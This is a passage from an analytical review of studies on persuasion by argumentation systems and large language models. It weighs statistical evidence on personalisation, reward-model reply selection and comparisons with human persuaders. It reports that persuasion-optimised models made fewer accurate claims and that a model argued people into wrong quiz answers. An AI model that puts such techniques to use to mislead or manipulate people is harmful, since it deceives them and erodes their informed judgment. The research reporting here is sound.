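Hadoux and colleagues called the strategic system "superior" to the baseline in the abstract of their preprint. In the journal abstract they said only that they had compared the two, but in the text they still concluded that the strategic system did better. They based this conclusion on a separate test for each system, which found that people's views changed significantly after they talked to the strategic system (p = 0.018) but not after they talked to the baseline (p = 0.84).

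But each test compares one system with no change, and neither compares the two systems with each other. If one diet produces a weight loss just large enough to be significant and another produces a loss just too small, the first may still be no better than the second.

A direct comparison of the systems, however, found no significant difference between the two groups' final ratings (p = 0.99). That test combines people the systems were pushing in opposite directions, but p was still 0.77 among the roughly 80% whom the systems urged to keep the fees. The paper doesn't test the difference between the average shifts, which was only 0.023. But it gives the average size of people's changes regardless of direction, which sets a minimum for how much people varied. Even if people varied by only that minimum, an ordinary t-test on the difference would give a p-value of about 0.5. Detecting a true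 difference that small would take more than 2,000 people per system.

The baseline's p-value of 0.84 also looks unreliable. For the minority who began in favour of the fees, success meant a higher rating, and their average rating rose with both systems. Yet the p-values for this group are 0.85 and 0.94, which is what a one-sided test gives when it is run in the wrong direction. If the overall test had the same flaw, it counted some of the baseline's successes as failures. Among the majority alone, the p-values were 0.004 for the strategic system and 0.16 for the baseline, a much smaller contrast.

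The study also shows that winning an argument can do little to persuade people. The strategic system answered every argument the participant raised in 83% of its conversations, and the baseline did so in 65%. Under standard argumentation theory, those participants should have accepted the system's conclusion, but their average shifts were only 0.165 with the strategic system and 0.203 with the baseline.

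Two related studies, summarised by Hadoux and colleagues, found that matching arguments to a person's concerns made them more persuasive. Hadoux and Hunter (2019) tested a system on 100 people, using arguments about commuting by bicycle. It chose the counterargument that addressed the person's main concern, and was more persuasive than choosing at random. Chalaguine and Hunter (2020) built a chatbot with more than 1,000 crowdsourced arguments about university fees. People typed freely, and the chatbot found the closest argument on its list, then replied with one that seemed to address the same concern. It was also more persuasive than its baseline.

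Both systems used a simple rule about what matters to the person and did not plan several moves ahead. The rule may be what helps, with planning adding little, but the fee study doesn't show whether this is true because its strategic system combined beliefs, concerns and planning.

### Programs that write their own arguments

Large language models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text. They can answer typed replies, so they need neither an argument graph nor a hidden operator. But researchers no longer know in advance which arguments the program will use, or whether those arguments are true.

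*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by these models. In three experiments, 19 models tried to change the views of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

The language-model studies address some of the same questions as Rosenfeld and Kraus, but there is no sign that the questions came from SPA. Hackenburg and colleagues do not cite SPA in their preprint, and they trace their questions to fears about political influence. Other researchers in this field cite microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to particular people or groups, and gaps in earlier language-model studies as reasons for their work.

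Hackenburg and colleagues' results are also hard to compare with SPA's, because they measured an average shift in points, while Rosenfeld and Kraus counted the people who moved from one answer to another. If everyone moves up by 10 points on a scale where 50 separates opposition from support, the average shift is 10 points wherever they start. But everyone changes sides if they all start at 45, and nobody does if they all start at 60.

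Hackenburg and colleagues also measured the shift against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. SPA's figure of 27% includes any students who would have changed their rating anyway, so there is no simple way to compare it with a shift of 10 points.

### Do machines match human persuaders?

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), a study of 200 people conducted in Hebrew, uses the measure most like SPA's. Participants answered five yes-or-no questions about public policy, such as whether to tax fatty foods, then answered them again after having a conversation or reading a partner's written opinions. People changed 19.2% of their answers after talking to a GPT-4 chatbot and 23.6% after talking to a person.

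The difference was not significant, but as with SPA, that doesn't show the two were equal. Each figure comes from 50 people and 250 answers. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the chatbot's difference from humans would run from about −12 to +3 percentage points. The comparison also shares a weakness with SPA's, because the human partners were told to discuss the topics but weren't asked to persuade anyone. The chatbot was told to be assertive and use examples.

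In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans hold short, structured debates with either GPT-4 or another person, and told them to be as persuasive as possible. Participants rated their agreement with the debate topic from 1 to 5 before and after. When GPT-4 had no personal information about its opponent, its persuasiveness did not differ significantly from that of humans. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 22% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, but the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher.

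Given personal information, GPT-4 raised those odds by 81% compared with human debaters (interval 26% to 161%). The corresponding increase in probability is smaller. If 30% of people would end up agreeing with a human opponent, about 44% would end up agreeing with GPT-4.

People who are paid to persuade are a tougher comparison for a model. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025; an earlier version listed Schoenegger as first author) had 1,242 people take part in an online quiz as quiz takers or persuaders. The human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for, and the quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. The 95% interval for the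 difference is 4.7 to 10.6 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the model did better at this task.

Those percentages include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so accuracy is a better measure of influence. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

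Several findings limit how far this result can be generalised. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by about one point with each further question, mostly because people became less willing to believe it when it argued for wrong answers. The human persuaders also wrote much less, averaging 14 words per question to Claude's 70. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not differ significantly from the humans overall (62.6% against 59.3%, p = 0.07), although this comparison used human results from the earlier experiment.

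*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. It concluded that language models can match human persuaders, but that their success depends strongly on how people use them. The choice of model, the design of the conversation and the topic together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. That figure comes from only 12 estimates, so some of it could be due to chance.

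SPA's experiments had only 15 conversations each, and later studies give far stronger evidence that a machine can persuade as well as ordinary people can. It is less clear whether a machine can match skilled professionals, because the human persuaders in these studies were mostly members of the public recruited online.

### Does modelling the individual help?

The debate study by Salvi and colleagues at first seemed to show a large benefit from personal information. In some debates, GPT-4 received its opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The original paper gave a p-value of 0.04 for the comparison between GPT-4 with and without these facts.

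In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, and the estimated increase in odds is 49%, with an interval from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. GPT-4 beat humans significantly when it had personal information but not when it lacked it. As in the university fees study, this does not establish that the information made the difference. It may well have helped, but the study was too small to tell.

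In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) compared GPT-4 messages tailored to people's personal attributes with messages written for everyone. Both kinds were persuasive, but the tailored ones had no detectable advantage.

The much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues did find that personalisation helped, but only slightly. They tried giving the model people's initial views and their reasons for them, training it on conversations that included personal details, and using those details to select its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without it. No method added more than one point. Because the study had so many participants, a large benefit from these kinds of personalisation is unlikely.

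The experiments on personalisation measured the value of giving a language model extra information about a person, on top of whatever it learned by talking to them. Even without personal details, a model reads each reply before writing its next message, so if someone says that they care about cost, it can talk about cost. SPA also learned about the persuadee from their replies during the conversation, so these experiments don't show that its attempt to model the persuadee was pointless.

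Comparing conversations with fixed messages is a better way to measure how much adapting helps. Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o shifted views by 6.1 points, and talking with the model shifted them by 2.9 points more. For the newer GPT-4.5, the message shifted views by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. But conversations also give people more arguments and hold their attention for longer, so the whole gain can't be attributed to adapting to the individual. Havin and Kleinman, using a far smaller sample, found no significant difference between conversations and written opinions.

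*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) concludes that models can persuade without planning based on theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. In one experiment, a person or OpenAI's model o3 tried to get someone to choose a particular policy, and either knew that person's values or did not. The experiment is limited because it kept only 184 of 413 trials. It dropped 182 because the first choice of the person being persuaded did not fit their assigned values.

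### Does choosing the message carefully help?

Another part of the study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the closest large-scale equivalent to the comparison of SPA with its baseline. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how persuasive a possible reply will be. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. They compared this with the same language model replying without the selection step.

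For the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, which are openly available, the selection added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3 points, an increase of about a third. For commercial models, it added only 0.63 points to 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been too similar to each other for selection to matter much. If so, choosing among 20 arguments would also help SPA only if some of them were much more persuasive than others.

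Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect (+0.26 points). The reward model seems to have helped in a way that imitation did not, perhaps because it scored each reply in the context of a particular conversation.

Telling a language model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points of persuasion compared with the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, about as much as the reward model added on the open models. Some strategies from psychology, including moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own moral values), did worse than the basic instruction. Across the different instructions, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. This partly agrees with SPA's formula, which gave a higher score for every supporting argument.

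However, the increase in claims can't easily explain the reward model's success. The model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. It must have selected for other qualities too, unless claims matter more in some conversations than in others.

Optimising for persuasion also made the models less accurate. The reward model reduced the share of accurate claims in the open models by 2.2 percentage points. The drop was larger when one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, with 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. SPA did not face this problem in the same way, because its arguments came from a fixed list that people could check beforehand.

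Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction, personalisation and training had an average effect of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 26.1 points among people who had started out disagreeing. People who disagree have more room to move on the scale, but this still contrasts with SPA's first experiment, in which none of the students who changed their rating had been against the proposal. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

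None of this tests planning several moves ahead. The reward model scored the replies available at each turn without simulating how the person might answer and what the system could say after that. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) came closer to SPA's design. Its program tries to persuade people to donate to charity, choosing among 27 strategies, such as appealing to logic or praising the user, and updating its estimate of the person's personality at every turn. It learned from simulated conversations in which a language model played the potential donor, much as SPA practised on made-up persuadees.

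Zeng and colleagues reported that the personality estimates improved the program's results, but they tested this only on simulated donors, so it's unclear whether the benefit would carry over to people. The simulation is imperfect. In the paper's example conversation, when asked how much it would like to give, the simulated donor asks the fundraiser whether two dollars would feel comfortable.
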